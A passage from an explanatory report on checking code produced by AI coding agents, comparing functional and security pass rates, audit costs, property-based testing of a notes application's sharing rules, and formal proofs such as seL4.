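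Functional checks may be enough to rank agents if hidden faults affect all the agents about equally, which is often roughly true, but not always. In Wu and colleagues' results, Kimi K3 produced working code for about 90% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 73.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced code that was both working and secure slightly more often, at 18.0% against 16.4%. A buyer who cares about security would want to see both rates.

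Every extra check takes time and, like an extra substep, adds another chance of wrongly failing a sound application. Deng and colleagues' audit took about 39 minutes of computing and 14 million tokens per application, before any human review. After they merged duplicate reports, 44% of the suspected vulnerabilities remained unconfirmed.

Property-based testing often gives the most benefit for the effort among the more demanding methods. The tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis or fast-check generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that violates the rule. For the notes application, one rule might be that any text the application accepts comes back unchanged after a reload. If a test fails, the tool looks for the simplest input that still causes the failure, such as a single apostrophe.

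The same method works for the sharing rules. A script can have three users create, share and delete notes in a random order while it keeps its own list of who may read each note. After every step, it requests each note from the server as each user and checks the replies against the list. The list takes only a few lines of code and gives the right answer for any sequence, so the tester doesn't have to work out each case. The method is worth the effort when a rule is simple to state but has to hold in many situations, as with permissions, invoice totals and file imports. It is much less useful for judging whether a page is easy to understand.

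A formal proof goes further and shows that code follows a precisely written rule for every possible input. It can take a great deal of work. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years, though that was long before coding agents could help. Proof is most likely to be worthwhile for a small piece of code that rarely changes and could do serious harm if it were wrong, such as the part of a bank's software that moves money or the part of a medical system that controls access to records.

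For the notes application, evaluators could prove that the function deciding who may read a note never gives the wrong answer. They would still need to send requests directly to the server as Ben, because the server might have another route to the notes that never calls the function. The proof also covers only the written specification. If that doesn't say what should happen to shared notes when Ana closes her account, Ben may still be able to read them.
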